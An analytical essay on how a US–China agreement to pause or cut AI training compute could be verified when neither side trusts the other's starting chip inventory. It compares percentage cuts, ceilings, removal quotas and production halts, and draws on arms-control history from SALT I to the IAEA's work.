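# Verifying staged cuts or pauses in AI training compute when the starting inventory is not trusted

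## What would be paused or cut, and what a starting inventory is

An agreement to pause or cut AI training would require states or companies to stop the largest training runs for new AI models, or to reduce the stock of computer chips used for them. Verification means checking that the other side has done so. The United States and China matter most here, since most frontier AI development happens in those two countries and neither would take the other's word. The first difficulty is that a cut is measured from a starting inventory, meaning what each side held at the beginning. If neither side believes the other's account of that inventory, it is not obvious what an inspector could confirm later.

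### Compute, chips and clusters

To train a model, developers run a very long calculation over a large body of text and other data, gradually adjusting the model's internal numbers (its weights). *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations in that calculation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A single multiplication is one FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. The paper's draft treaty, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a limit both models exceed, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

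The calculation runs on AI chips, processors that do enormous numbers of multiplications at once. The common yardstick is Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022. An *H100-equivalent* expresses any chip's speed as a multiple of one H100, so a chip twice as fast counts as two. The US Commerce Department uses a similar measure called "total processing performance". Its rule of November 16, 2026 requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that provides more than 12 million units of this performance to companies headquartered in China, which is roughly the capacity of 750 H100s according to Investing News Network's *Nvidia Pauses Advanced Chip Orders in Southeast Asia* (2026). Measuring only speed leaves out memory and the rate at which chips exchange data. Both matter a good deal for training, so two inventories with the same total may not be equally useful.

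A *cluster* is a group of chips with connections fast enough to work on one calculation together, and a *data centre* is the building that supplies them with power and cooling. Sizes vary widely. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts, while 100 of them fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision common in training. If it achieves 40 per cent of that in practice, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 29,000 chip-days, which is a month for 1,000 chips, three days for 10,000 and five years for 16. Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep up to 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of hardware in 2025, together outside a monitored facility. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) warn that distributed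 training could let several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each carry out one large run together.

### Training a model and running it

Running a trained model, for tasks such as answering questions or writing code, is called *inference*, and the same chips can do both training and inference. A company may train on a cluster in March and serve customers from it in April without changing the hardware. The number of chips a party holds therefore limits how much training it could do, but an outsider can learn little from that number about how much training it is doing.

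Training has two phases. Pre-training builds a model's basic capabilities and needs very large amounts of computing power, while post-training refines how the model performs particular tasks. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* reports that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects limits on Chinese developers' access to overseas computing power to hurt mainly the big pre-training runs behind flagship models. Verification proposals have also focused mostly on big runs. Scher and Thiergart concentrate on pre-training but concede that future agreements may have to cover post-training or inference too. Under the draft treaty, the first step in monitoring is to determine whether a chip is running an existing model or training a new one, so that current AI services can continue.

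### Pauses, staged cuts and the first count

A *pause* stops an activity for a period and leaves the equipment in place. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter asked for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The forum post *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* cites that request, then argues for a gentler measure. "Pacing", the preferred term in 2026, is vaguer. In AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, it means controlling when AIs above a given level of capability are built, either in one country or internationally.

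A *staged cut* reduces the chips or computing power a party holds or uses in steps, with a check after each step before the next is due. Most versions are *stock limits*, which limit how many chips or how much computing power a party has. A pause is a *use limit*, which limits what chips do.

The *starting inventory*, or baseline, is the count of chips, sites or models on the date the limit takes effect. It is normally a *declaration* at first, meaning a party's own unchecked statement of what it holds. In a hypothetical case, a state declares one million H100-equivalents and promises to retire a fifth of them, and inspectors correctly confirm that 200,000 were shredded. If the state also held 500,000 that it never declared, known as the *hidden remainder*, it has given up about 13 per cent of its computing power, not 20.

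Papers on AI agreements tend to cover this stage only briefly. Scher and Thiergart describe initially locating chips, through self-reports plus physical inspection or through monitoring of the factories that make them, and then keeping them under watch. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that states will declare most of their existing chips when they join the regime, and rely on detection to find the rest. They add that if inspectors could track every new chip from the factory onwards, they would need to search for hidden capacity only once, at entry. I think this makes the first count more important, since a chip it misses can stay outside the regime until someone happens to find it.

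### Correct and complete

A declaration can be incorrect or incomplete. Suppose a divorce court orders each spouse to list every bank account, and the husband lists four. His wife's lawyer writes to the four banks, and each confirms the account and its balance. The list is *correct*, meaning everything in it is as stated. But it is *complete* only if it leaves nothing out, and the lawyer still doesn't know whether he has a fifth account at another bank.

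Checking correctness is a finite task, which in this case takes four letters. To check completeness, the lawyer has no list to work from. However many accounts she confirms, there could still be an undeclared one, and a single undeclared account would make the declaration incomplete. She can search the likely places, or compare what the husband earned with what he spent to see whether money is missing, but at some point she has to decide that she has looked hard enough.

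To check declared chips, an inspector can visit the data centre, count the racks and read the serial numbers. This largely establishes whether the declaration is correct for that site. But if nobody can find the undeclared sites, Koopmanschap and Barten write, "the regime monitors only the compute that actors choose to show".

### Why a first count would meet with disbelief

A starting inventory can be wrong even without bad faith, partly because companies rent chips across borders. Chinese companies get an estimated 24 per cent of China's AI computing power by remote access to chips in other countries, above all Malaysia, according to an Institute for Progress report cited in Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. A rack of American-designed chips may be in Malaysia, belong to a firm from Singapore or Dubai, and be used by Alibaba or ByteDance. Three governments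 could each declare it, or each leave it to the others. Some of this capacity may also move because of the November rule. Operators who already serve Chinese clients above the limit need US permission by February 17, 2027 to continue, and people in the industry told the newspaper that some smaller suppliers may prefer to stop operating openly and smuggle their chips into China.

The same think tank estimates that smuggling already supplies nearly as much of China's computing power as renting does. Owners of smuggled chips have good reason to hide them from the US government, and quite possibly from China's official statisticians too. According to a US indictment described in Mint, an American export-control officer went to a warehouse in Southeast Asia in December 2025 to verify a company's servers, and the company showed the officer dummies with stickers peeled from the real machines. The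 real servers, worth at least $510 million, had allegedly gone to China. The case is still open, but if the allegation is true, even an in-person check of correctness can fail.

Military sites raise a different problem, because a government may leave them off the list for ordinary security reasons, and outsiders could not tell that omission from cheating. China's armed forces have sought to use AI to speed up their decisions, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and the computers for such work must be housed somewhere. Governments are unlikely to let a rival's inspectors into these sites early in an agreement.

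Companies also have secrets, since a competitor could learn a lot about a developer's plans from how many chips it owns and how it uses them. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their proposal. Koopmanschap and Barten set commercial and sovereignty objections aside, but admit that these may become an obstacle before any technical limit does.

A government may also leave chips out of its declaration because it doesn't know about them. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare call for a registry of chip locations, which suggests that no adequate one exists. Using public sources, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company. Some of the remaining 4.5 million belong to smaller firms that a determined search could identify, and intelligence agencies presumably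 know more than Epoch does. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten think that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner. A state could therefore honestly sign an incomplete declaration, and a rival that found the gap would have trouble telling whether it was deliberate.

### The political position in late 2026

As of early December 2026, the United States and China have no agreement to cut or pause training compute, and there is no public sign of one between any other states. OpenAI paused some of its own training during the year, but it did so unilaterally, and no rival verified the pause.

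Calls to go further grew over the summer. On September 12 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed slowing frontier development and urged Washington to seek international limits with Beijing. He also proposed measures to preserve the American lead, including a block on chip sales to China. Two days later a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman accused the American executives of spreading threat narratives, and Global Times, a state newspaper, called the idea part of a cold-war playbook, according to The Insider, citing the Washington Post. Trump rejected a slowdown the same day. The analyst Poe Zhao, interviewed by The Indian Express, reads the ministry's reply more narrowly, as a response to the framing and not a position on any particular mechanism. The reply's wording seems to support that reading, but it gives little reason for optimism.

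In September the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Both official texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), mention neither a pause nor a cut in their passages on AI. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks contains that agreement. On the same trip Trump spoke of careful oversight, though his declared policy was still to oppose "anything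 to control or stifle" the technology. The next meeting was due in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

The case for relying on on-site inspections is persuasive for places the inspectors know about, but much weaker for places they don't. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that politics is the only obstacle left, because inspectors could work inside laboratories and data centres, question the staff and examine the hardware by hand. But Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a state determined to conceal computing capacity might hide facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Two governments that insisted on settling the inventory first could spend years on it while training continued. Which steps can they verify before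 both sides accept a first count?

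## Which limits depend on a starting count and which do not

A limit depends on a starting count when the parties word it as a reduction from that count. To verify that a party has cut its chips by a quarter, inspectors need to know how many it had at the start. To verify that it holds no more than a million chips, they need to know only how many it has now. This difference remains even when the two limits require the same reduction, as they do for a party that starts with about 1.33 million chips.

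### Five commitments

Let S₀ be a party's total stock of chips on the start date, measured in H100-equivalents, and let S be its total stock on the day of a later check. Both totals include hidden chips.

| Commitment | What the party has to do | What inspectors have to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage cut of share r | Bring its stock down so that S ≤ (1 − r) × S₀ | The whole stock at the start and the whole stock now |
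| Fixed ceiling of C chips | Keep S ≤ C | The whole stock now |
| Removal of a stated number, R | Destroy working chips worth R | That these particular chips were genuine and no longer exist |
| Ban on training runs above F FLOP | Carry out no single run larger than F | What the known chips are doing, and that no unknown group of chips could do such a run |
| Halt to new chips | Make and acquire none after the start date | What the factories produce and where it goes |

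S₀ appears only in the first row, the percentage cut. That limit is undefined until someone supplies the baseline, while the other four commitments are defined from the day of signature.

Published proposals for AI agreements mostly avoid percentages. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four give numerical thresholds, all of them absolute. Scher and colleagues' ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP is the strictest, and two other proposals would prohibit runs only above 10²⁷. Those two also prohibit processing speeds above 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP per second, roughly the speeds of 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, mention 10²⁵ FLOP as an initial ceiling for a training run and would add quotas on chip production. Politicians use percentages more naturally because they sound fair between parties of unequal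 size, and a negotiation about staged cuts could easily end up with them.

### What a hidden remainder does to a percentage cut

Let D be the stock a party declares and H its hidden remainder, so that it really holds D + H. It promises to cut by a share r and keeps the promise as far as anyone can see, removing rD chips. It then has

(1 − r)D + H

chips left, and its true cut is

rD / (D + H).

The true cut is therefore the promised cut multiplied by the share of chips that the party declared. If a party declared 90 per cent of its chips, a promised cut of 50 per cent is a true cut of 45 per cent.

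For example, a party might declare 2,000,000 H100-equivalents and hide another 200,000. These figures are invented, but Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate of how many chips worldwide have no known owner is high enough to allow for a hidden stock of that size.

| Promised cut | Declared chips left | Hidden chips | Hidden share of the total | True cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 2,000,000 | 200,000 | 9% | 0% |
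| 50% | 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 17% | 45% |
| 75% | 500,000 | 200,000 | 29% | 68% |
| 90% | 200,000 | 200,000 | 50% | 82% |

The true cut falls short of the promised one by r times the share hidden at the start, so the shortfall in this case cannot exceed nine percentage points. Most people could probably accept that if the aim were simply to have fewer AI chips in the world.

The hidden share looks much worse, rising from 9 per cent to half even though no more chips have been hidden. This matters to an honest party because an omission it could have tolerated at the start puts it at a greater disadvantage after each cut. Suppose a rival also starts with 2,000,000 chips, hides none and makes the same cuts. The cheating party begins with 10 per cent more chips than its rival. It has 40 per cent more after the 75 per cent stage and twice as many after the 90 per cent stage.

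The 200,000 hidden chips can do exactly as much secret training after the last cut as before the first, even though their share of the total has risen. Whether that amount is dangerous is a separate question. Scher and colleagues argue that risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips and not just on their proportion. They are answering people who would ignore existing chips because new ones will soon outnumber them, but the point applies equally to a shrinking stock. The rising share does determine how exposed the honest side is if it keeps cutting.

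The other side can use the formula without knowing H exactly. If it is confident that H is no larger than some maximum, it can put in that maximum to get the smallest possible true cut. For example, suppose it wants a true cut of at least 50 per cent and is confident that there are no more than 1,000,000 hidden chips. It can ask for 75 per cent of the declared 2,000,000 to be removed, because that is 1,500,000 chips, half of the most there could be in total (3,000,000).

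This approach makes a party that hid nothing give up three quarters of its chips under an agreement meant to halve them. The party can avoid the extra cut only by showing that its declaration was complete. A tighter upper bound on H would make the extra cut smaller, which is the practical reason to estimate the hidden remainder even if nobody expects an exact figure.

### Limits that need completeness instead

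A fixed ceiling of 1,000,000 chips is the same limit whether a party started with three million or half a million. Verifying it still requires a complete count of the party's current chips, because if inspectors count exactly 1,000,000 and the party has any others, it is over the limit.

A fixed ceiling and a percentage cut from a declared baseline differ in what happens when somebody finds a mistake. Suppose inspectors discover 200,000 undeclared chips in the third year. Under a ceiling, the chips count against the limit at once, whenever the party acquired them. Under a 25 per cent cut from a declared 2,000,000, the date matters. If the party already had the chips on the start date, the true baseline was 2,200,000 and the permitted stock rises from 1,500,000 to 1,650,000. The party would then have gained a larger allowance by hiding chips, unless the drafters had ruled this out. If the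 party acquired the chips later, the baseline stands. Someone would have to decide which account is true from evidence three years old.

A training ban also needs a complete inventory, but only down to a certain size. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to conceal a forbidden training run. A party can use a declared cluster without reporting the run, or use a cluster that nobody else knows about.

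For the known chips, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that each data centre keep a record of what its chips did and that inspectors check it. The operator then has to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. As a rough illustration, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes 29,000 chip-days, the figure given earlier, and a centre with 10,000 H100s has 300,000 chip-days in a month. If inspectors can account for only 90 per cent of these, the 30,000 left unexplained are just enough for the run, whereas at 99 per cent the remaining 3,000 are far too few.

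This sum covers only chips on the inspectors' list, and a party could split a run between listed and unlisted chips. It could complete the same forbidden run with 15,000 unexplained chip-days at a declared centre and 15,000 more at a hidden one, though neither amount would be enough alone. Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer against this, for example checking each category against half of the overall limit. A higher threshold also makes omissions less serious, since a run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes a thousand times as many chip-days as one of 10²⁴, but it permits much larger models.

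A training ban can therefore require an inventory even though the ban itself does not refer to one. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would require each party to submit a register of all its clusters above 16 H100-equivalents within 120 days of the start, and to update it at least every 90 days. The register would list the clusters' location, type, quantity and, where possible, serial numbers. *The Closing Window* (2026), which takes that draft as its model, describes a regime in which states gather all clusters above a certain size into monitored data centres and send new chips nowhere else. In both schemes, inspectors use the register to decide where to look, and nobody uses it to calculate an allowance. If a party lists 50,000 chips that do not exist, inspectors waste some time, but the training limit does not loosen. Omissions are more harmful because they leave chips unsupervised.

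### Limits that inspectors can check without a total

Inspectors can verify the removal of a stated number of chips while knowing very little about the rest of the party's stock. If a party promises to destroy 500,000 H100-equivalents, inspectors can examine the chips, watch them being shredded and add up the total. Baker and colleagues point out that a verifier can skip some steps when a claim is narrow, such as a positive claim about how particular chips were used. The claim that these chips have been destroyed is similarly narrow, because hidden chips elsewhere cannot make it false. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 took this approach to some of its cuts, naming the ships to be scrapped.

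Scher and colleagues' draft treats broken and surplus chips as functional until officials certify their destruction. This is sensible under a ceiling, where a party might otherwise declare working chips broken. Under a removal quota, the same rule would let a party fill the quota with chips that were already broken, so inspectors would need to test a sample before the chips are destroyed.

A larger weakness is that the party can buy replacements. If it shreds 500,000 chips and buys 500,000 new ones, it has met its commitment but has as many chips as before. Removing chips achieves little unless the party also stops acquiring new ones.

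Inspectors can verify a halt in chip production at the factories, without knowing what data centres already hold. They do need a complete list of factories, but that is far easier to establish than a complete count of existing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten count only a handful of plants worldwide for the critical steps, and consider it infeasible at present to build a secret one that could make frontier AI chips. A halt does not remove existing undeclared chips, but it prevents new production from adding to them.

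Scher and colleagues would stop chip production only at plants where inspectors cannot track the chips, and would allow annual limits on output elsewhere. They treat a ban on all new AI chips as a fallback in case tracking fails or smuggling cannot be stopped, and acknowledge that the world would lose whatever useful work those chips could have done. An annual limit needs no starting count if the treaty sets it as a number of chips. If the treaty sets the limit as a percentage of last year's output, such as 90 per cent, the dispute over the starting count returns, now about the factories' production records.

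Baker and colleagues regard rules on making and acquiring hardware as a costly way to gain time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) gives a reason why a long pause may be hard to sustain without such rules. It examines Plan A, an AI Futures Project proposal in which the United States and China pause frontier development in 2035 and restart in 2040, with declared compute, inspectors who count chips, and training only in audited clusters. If a pause limits only training, computing power keeps growing, so a secret project needs less and less time to catch up with the frozen frontier. For example, a covert run that would take two years at the start takes one year once the project has doubled its chips, which leaves the other side half as long to detect it.

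Removal and a halt work best as a pair. If A is the number of chips a party adds between the start and the check, and no others leave the stock, then

S = S₀ − R + A.

If inspectors confirm that A is zero, they know the stock has fallen by exactly R, even if they don't know how many chips the party had at the start (S₀) or has now.

The parties could build a staged cut this way, each destroying 250,000 chips every half-year and adding no new ones. Neither side would learn what share of its stock the other had given up. After destroying 500,000 chips, a party that started with 2,000,000 would lose a quarter of its computing power, while one that started with 2,500,000 would lose only a fifth. A government that suspects it is making the larger sacrifice may refuse to continue, and closer monitoring of the destruction would not reassure it.

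### Who gains by overstating and who by understating

A percentage cut gives a party a reason to declare more chips than it has. Suppose it holds 2,000,000 and declares 2,400,000. A 25 per cent cut allows it to keep 1,800,000, so it removes 200,000 real chips, or 10 per cent of what it had. If it declared about 2,670,000, it could meet the target without removing any.

Inspectors have a decent chance of catching an overstatement, because it is an error of correctness. They can ask to see all 2,400,000 declared chips, and 400,000 will be missing. But they have to count before the first removal. If the party declares in January and admits inspectors in July, it can show them 1,800,000 chips and say that it scrapped the other 600,000 in the spring. Scher and colleagues' draft would rule out this excuse by forbidding parties to destroy AI chips without oversight.

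A party can also inflate its baseline without lying. It might buy chips in the months before the start date, or keep old ones it would normally have discarded. It might include capacity that it rents abroad and later "cut" by letting the contract lapse, though the chips stay in the same building and another customer uses them. Setting the start date before negotiations become public would help against a buying spree, but the earlier the date, the harder it is to reconstruct what anyone held.

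A ceiling instead tempts a party to declare too few chips. With a limit of 1,500,000, the same party should remove 500,000 of its 2,000,000 chips. If it hides 200,000 and declares 1,800,000, it has to remove only 300,000 and actually keeps 1,700,000. A training ban also tempts parties to hide chips, since inspectors won't monitor chips that aren't on any list. These are errors of completeness, which a count of the declared chips won't expose.

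Combining a percentage cut with a ceiling does not necessarily cancel the two incentives, because a party can hide working chips and declare dead ones at the same time. For example, a party with 2,000,000 working chips could hide 200,000 of them and put 200,000 dead ones in the declared racks. It would still declare 2,000,000 chips, which would match even an accurate outside estimate of its stock. When a 25 per cent cut fell due, it could hand over 500,000 chips, including all the dead ones. It would then have given up only 300,000 working chips, or 15 per cent, and would still have 200,000 that nobody was monitoring. A matching total is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, and inspectors also have to check whether the individual chips on the list work.

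Under a removal quota, a party might misstate its stock before the treaty sets the number to remove, but would gain nothing by doing so afterward. If negotiators set that number at a fifth of what each side says it owns, both sides will want to understate their stocks. A halt to new chips mostly avoids these incentives as long as inspectors verify it at the factories. If they instead compared later stocks with the first declaration, a party could overstate its starting stock and fill the gap with new chips.

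### "No baseline, no verifiable reduction"

A sceptic could object that all this detail is beside the point, since nobody can verify a reduction from an unknown quantity. Set out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. A reduction is a fall from an earlier quantity to a smaller, later one.
2. To verify a fall, inspectors have to know both quantities.
3. The earlier quantity is the starting inventory.
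4. Neither side can confirm the other's starting inventory.
5. Therefore neither side can verify the other's reduction.

Steps 1 and 3 are true by definition. Step 4 fairly describes the United States and China today if "confirm" means establishing an exact figure. Step 2 is false as a general claim. If inspectors watch 500,000 chips being destroyed and confirm that no new ones arrive, they have verified a cut of 500,000 without knowing the total before or after.

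Step 2 is much closer to the truth for a percentage cut, because a percentage can only be calculated from a total. But the conclusion is still too strong. If inspectors have checked the declared chips and kept new ones out, an upper bound on the hidden remainder is enough to verify that the cut was *at least* a certain size. The argument therefore rules out verifying a cut of exactly 25 per cent, but not one of at least, say, 20 per cent.

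The remaining commitments are not reductions in the sense of step 1. A party already below a ceiling can comply by doing nothing, a training ban does not require removing any chips, and a halt only prevents an increase. A dispute over the baseline does not justify postponing any of them.

The sceptic's stronger argument is that nobody can verify a limit without a complete count. This is true of ceilings and, above a certain cluster size, of training bans, however they are worded. The argument has little force against a removal quota or a halt, but those two leave the most freedom to a party that wants to train. A government that has shredded 500,000 chips in front of inspectors and bought no new ones may still have 1,500,000, and neither promise stops it from using them all for the largest training run in history.

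The easiest commitments to verify do not by themselves amount to a pause on training. A pause depends on a complete starting count, and nobody can fully prove that a count is complete. Baker and colleagues accept that a verifier will never be certain, and give 90 per cent confidence as an example of what it might consider sufficient. How much doubt a government can tolerate is as much a political judgement as a technical one, and negotiators faced the same question earlier over missiles and chemical weapons.

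## How arms control dealt with unknown starting stocks

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed their first limits on nuclear missiles in 1972 without exchanging inventories or admitting inspectors. Twenty years later, they had agreed to exchange lists of every long-range missile and to let each other count them. Over the same period, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, was learning how hard it is to show that a list is complete. Baker (2023) reviewed this history in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* and found that all the strongest inspection systems had grown out of weaker ones. Negotiators started with whatever they could check and asked for fuller counts later.

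### Counting what satellites could see

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks of 1969 to 1972 (SALT I) produced an Interim Agreement on offensive missiles. One article, cited in the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*, barred both sides from starting to build additional fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles (ICBMs) after July 1, 1972. A fixed launcher is usually a silo, a concrete shaft that takes many months to dig and cannot move. American analysts could verify the halt on construction by spotting new silos, even if their count of the old ones was slightly off.

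Submarines were harder, because the agreement froze launchers at the number "operational and under construction" on the day of signature (text reproduced in The Aerospace Corporation, 2021). The count of half-built submarines in another country's shipyards was easy to dispute, so the negotiators wrote figures into a protocol (Federation of American Scientists, 1972). Above 656 submarine launchers for the United States and 740 for the Soviet Union, a side could add another only by retiring an older launcher. The two sides agreed on these figures without verifying them, since neither could inspect the other's shipyards.

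The Soviets had rejected inspections for fear of espionage, Baker writes. Both sides relied instead on national technical means, in practice mostly satellites. They also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or use deliberate concealment against them, according to the State Department history in *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. Such a promise is a small concession and reveals nothing by itself, but it makes an outside count much more reliable.

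SALT I limited launchers rather than warheads. Warheads are small and hard to detect, which *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (Fetter 1998) lists among the usual reasons for thinking that complete disarmament could not be verified. A satellite cannot see a warhead in a storage bunker, but that warhead cannot reach another continent without a missile or a bomber. By limiting launchers, the two governments limited how much they could fire at short notice, though the number of stored warheads remained unknown. Either side could still fit more warheads to each missile, and both did.

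Later treaties dealt with unknown starting stocks through counting rules. SALT II, signed in 1979, counted every launcher of a given type if one had ever been tested with an intercontinental ballistic missile, according to the agreed statements published by the Federation of American Scientists. START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons, assigned each existing type of missile a fixed number of warheads from an agreed database, according to the text from the U.S. Department of State. The totals therefore did not depend on inspectors establishing how many warheads each missile actually carried. An AI agreement could similarly assume that every data centre held the largest number of chips its power supply could run, unless the owner proved a lower figure.

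SALT II was also the first of these agreements to include a shared inventory. The Federation of American Scientists (1979) gives the figures both sides accepted for November 1, 1978. The treaty capped launchers and bombers at 2,400 at entry into force and 2,250 from January 1981 (The American Presidency Project, *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*). The last three rows below are calculated from those numbers.

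| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers for land-based ICBMs | 1,054 | 1,398 |
| Launchers on submarines | 656 | 950 |
| Heavy bombers | 574 | 156 |
| Total | 2,284 | 2,504 |
| Excess over 2,400 | none | 104 |
| Excess over 2,250 | 34 | 254 |

The ceilings were absolute numbers, so they did not depend on this table. The table mainly showed that the two governments were counting the same objects in the same way, and how much each would have to scrap. (SALT II never entered into force, so neither was ever obliged to do so.) By then the United States had also been photographing Soviet silos for well over a decade, so it could compare the Soviet declaration with an estimate it already trusted. Nobody has an outside estimate that good for AI chips, given the 4.5 million that Epoch AI could not trace to an owner.

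### Lists, visits and missiles that nobody had listed

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It was the first treaty to combine a full exchange of data on such weapons with reliable checks on their destruction, according to *Nuclear Arms Reduction*, by the Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies. Each side declared the number, types, locations and dimensions of its missiles. Inspectors then visited the listed sites to check these declarations, in what were called baseline inspections. They later returned at short notice, up to an annual quota, and watched the missiles being destroyed. START I later applied much the same sequence to long-range weapons.

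Baker notes that most of this verification was simple. Inspectors counted objects and measured them with tape measures. At a few missile assembly plants, teams of 30 lived near the site and checked every outgoing item large enough to be a banned missile. But inspectors visited only declared facilities, so each government had to use its own satellites and spies to find any others.

A baseline inspection tested whether the list of declared missiles was correct, but did little to show that it was complete. This was tolerable under the INF Treaty because its limit was zero. Once the declared missiles were gone, any missile found later would be evidence of a violation, whether or not it belonged in the original count. Hidden missiles were also hard to keep in working order, since maintaining or improving them would have required test flights that the other side's radar could detect.

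The Soviet declaration omitted dozens of SS-23s, a banned type of missile that the Soviet Union had supplied to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria before signing. These missiles came to light in 1990 after the fall of communist governments, not through an inspection. They mattered little militarily compared with the roughly 2,700 missiles that the two sides destroyed, but they were on allies' territory, where inspectors had no right to look. Inspectors would face the same difficulty with chips that a company rents or stores in another country.

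A limit of zero, like the INF Treaty's, could apply to a narrow category such as unregistered clusters above a certain size. Banning all AI chips is not realistic, because hospitals, banks and search engines use them too.

### Trying to show that nothing is missing

The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to declare all their nuclear material and let the IAEA verify that none of it has gone into bombs. Until the 1990s, the agency concentrated on the sites that states declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, it emerged that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme, partly near research sites the agency was already inspecting (Office of Technology Assessment, *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency*, 1995). Governments responded by negotiating the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit undeclared places as well. But Baker concludes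 that the agency still depends on tips from national intelligence services to learn where to look.

The standard test of a nuclear declaration is a *material balance*. Inspectors add up what a state produced and received, subtract what it used, lost or shipped, and compare the result with what they can measure. The gap is known as material unaccounted for:

unaccounted for = (produced + received − used − lost − shipped) − measured

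The gap between recorded and measured stocks is seldom zero, even when a state audits itself with full access. UNIDIR's *Deferred Verification* (2017), a study from the UN's disarmament research institute, reports that American records showed 2.4 tonnes more plutonium than the 95.4 tonnes measured, while Britain had 0.22 tonnes more highly enriched uranium in store than its records showed. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for one bomb, so the American discrepancy equals about 300 bombs. Most of that discrepancy dates from before the late 1960s, when record-keeping was poor. If a state cannot reconcile its own records with its stocks, a foreign inspector has little hope of doing so exactly.

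South Africa is the best evidence that inspectors can reach a conclusion about an unknown starting stock. It had secretly built a few bombs and taken them apart before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. It had produced about 990 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, nearly half of it for weapons. The IAEA received the old production records and access to the plants, and by 1993 it judged the declared amount consistent with those records. The agency did not formally conclude that the country as a whole had no undeclared material until 2010, after South Africa had accepted the Additional Protocol. Canada had made a few hundred kilograms of plutonium long before, mostly for the United States, and it needed five years and more than 300,000 pages of documents to satisfy the agency.

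Both countries wanted the inspectors to succeed, and UNIDIR stresses how much their cooperation helped. Even so, it says some questions about South Africa may remain open, even though the programme was small. It expects the same work in a large nuclear-armed state to take decades. These cases give some confidence in inspectors' methods, but they are weak evidence of how well those methods would work on a rival that cooperates as little as it can.

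North Korea gave the agency an initial report in May 1992 and admitted separating less than 100 grams of plutonium, in a single batch in 1990. Inspectors took samples from the plant and dated them. One form of plutonium, plutonium-241, steadily decays into americium-241. Chemical separation removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since shows how long ago the separation took place. The samples indicated several separations in different years. The plutonium also did not match the waste that was supposed to come from the same batch.

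The agency had shown that the declaration was false, but it didn't know the true figure. To find out more, it asked to inspect two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. Inspectors can disprove a declaration by finding one clear contradiction, but they still need a correct figure to use as the baseline.

Iraq's missiles and its chemical and biological weapons posed the opposite problem. In the summer of 1991, Iraq secretly destroyed much of its remaining stock, with no inspectors present and few usable records. UN inspectors could work out roughly what Iraq had made and imported, and they knew what they had seen destroyed, but they could not tell whether the rest was gone or hidden. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded, partly because they believed Iraq was hiding weapons. The search that followed found no such stockpiles.

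Scher and colleagues' rule against destroying chips without oversight would therefore protect honest parties as well as their rivals, but it cannot help verify past disposals. Data-centre operators have been throwing out failed and outdated chips for years, often with nobody outside the company able to confirm it, so almost every party to a chip agreement would start with a smaller version of Iraq's gap. UNIDIR considers past removals difficult and probably impossible to verify even for plutonium, for which the United States keeps burial records accurate to the gram.

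A state can also let inspectors remove everything it declared while hiding other stocks. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The last of these left the country under international supervision in 2014. In 2017 international investigators held the Syrian government responsible for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Syria had either held back sarin or its ingredients, or made more.

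### Nuclear archaeology

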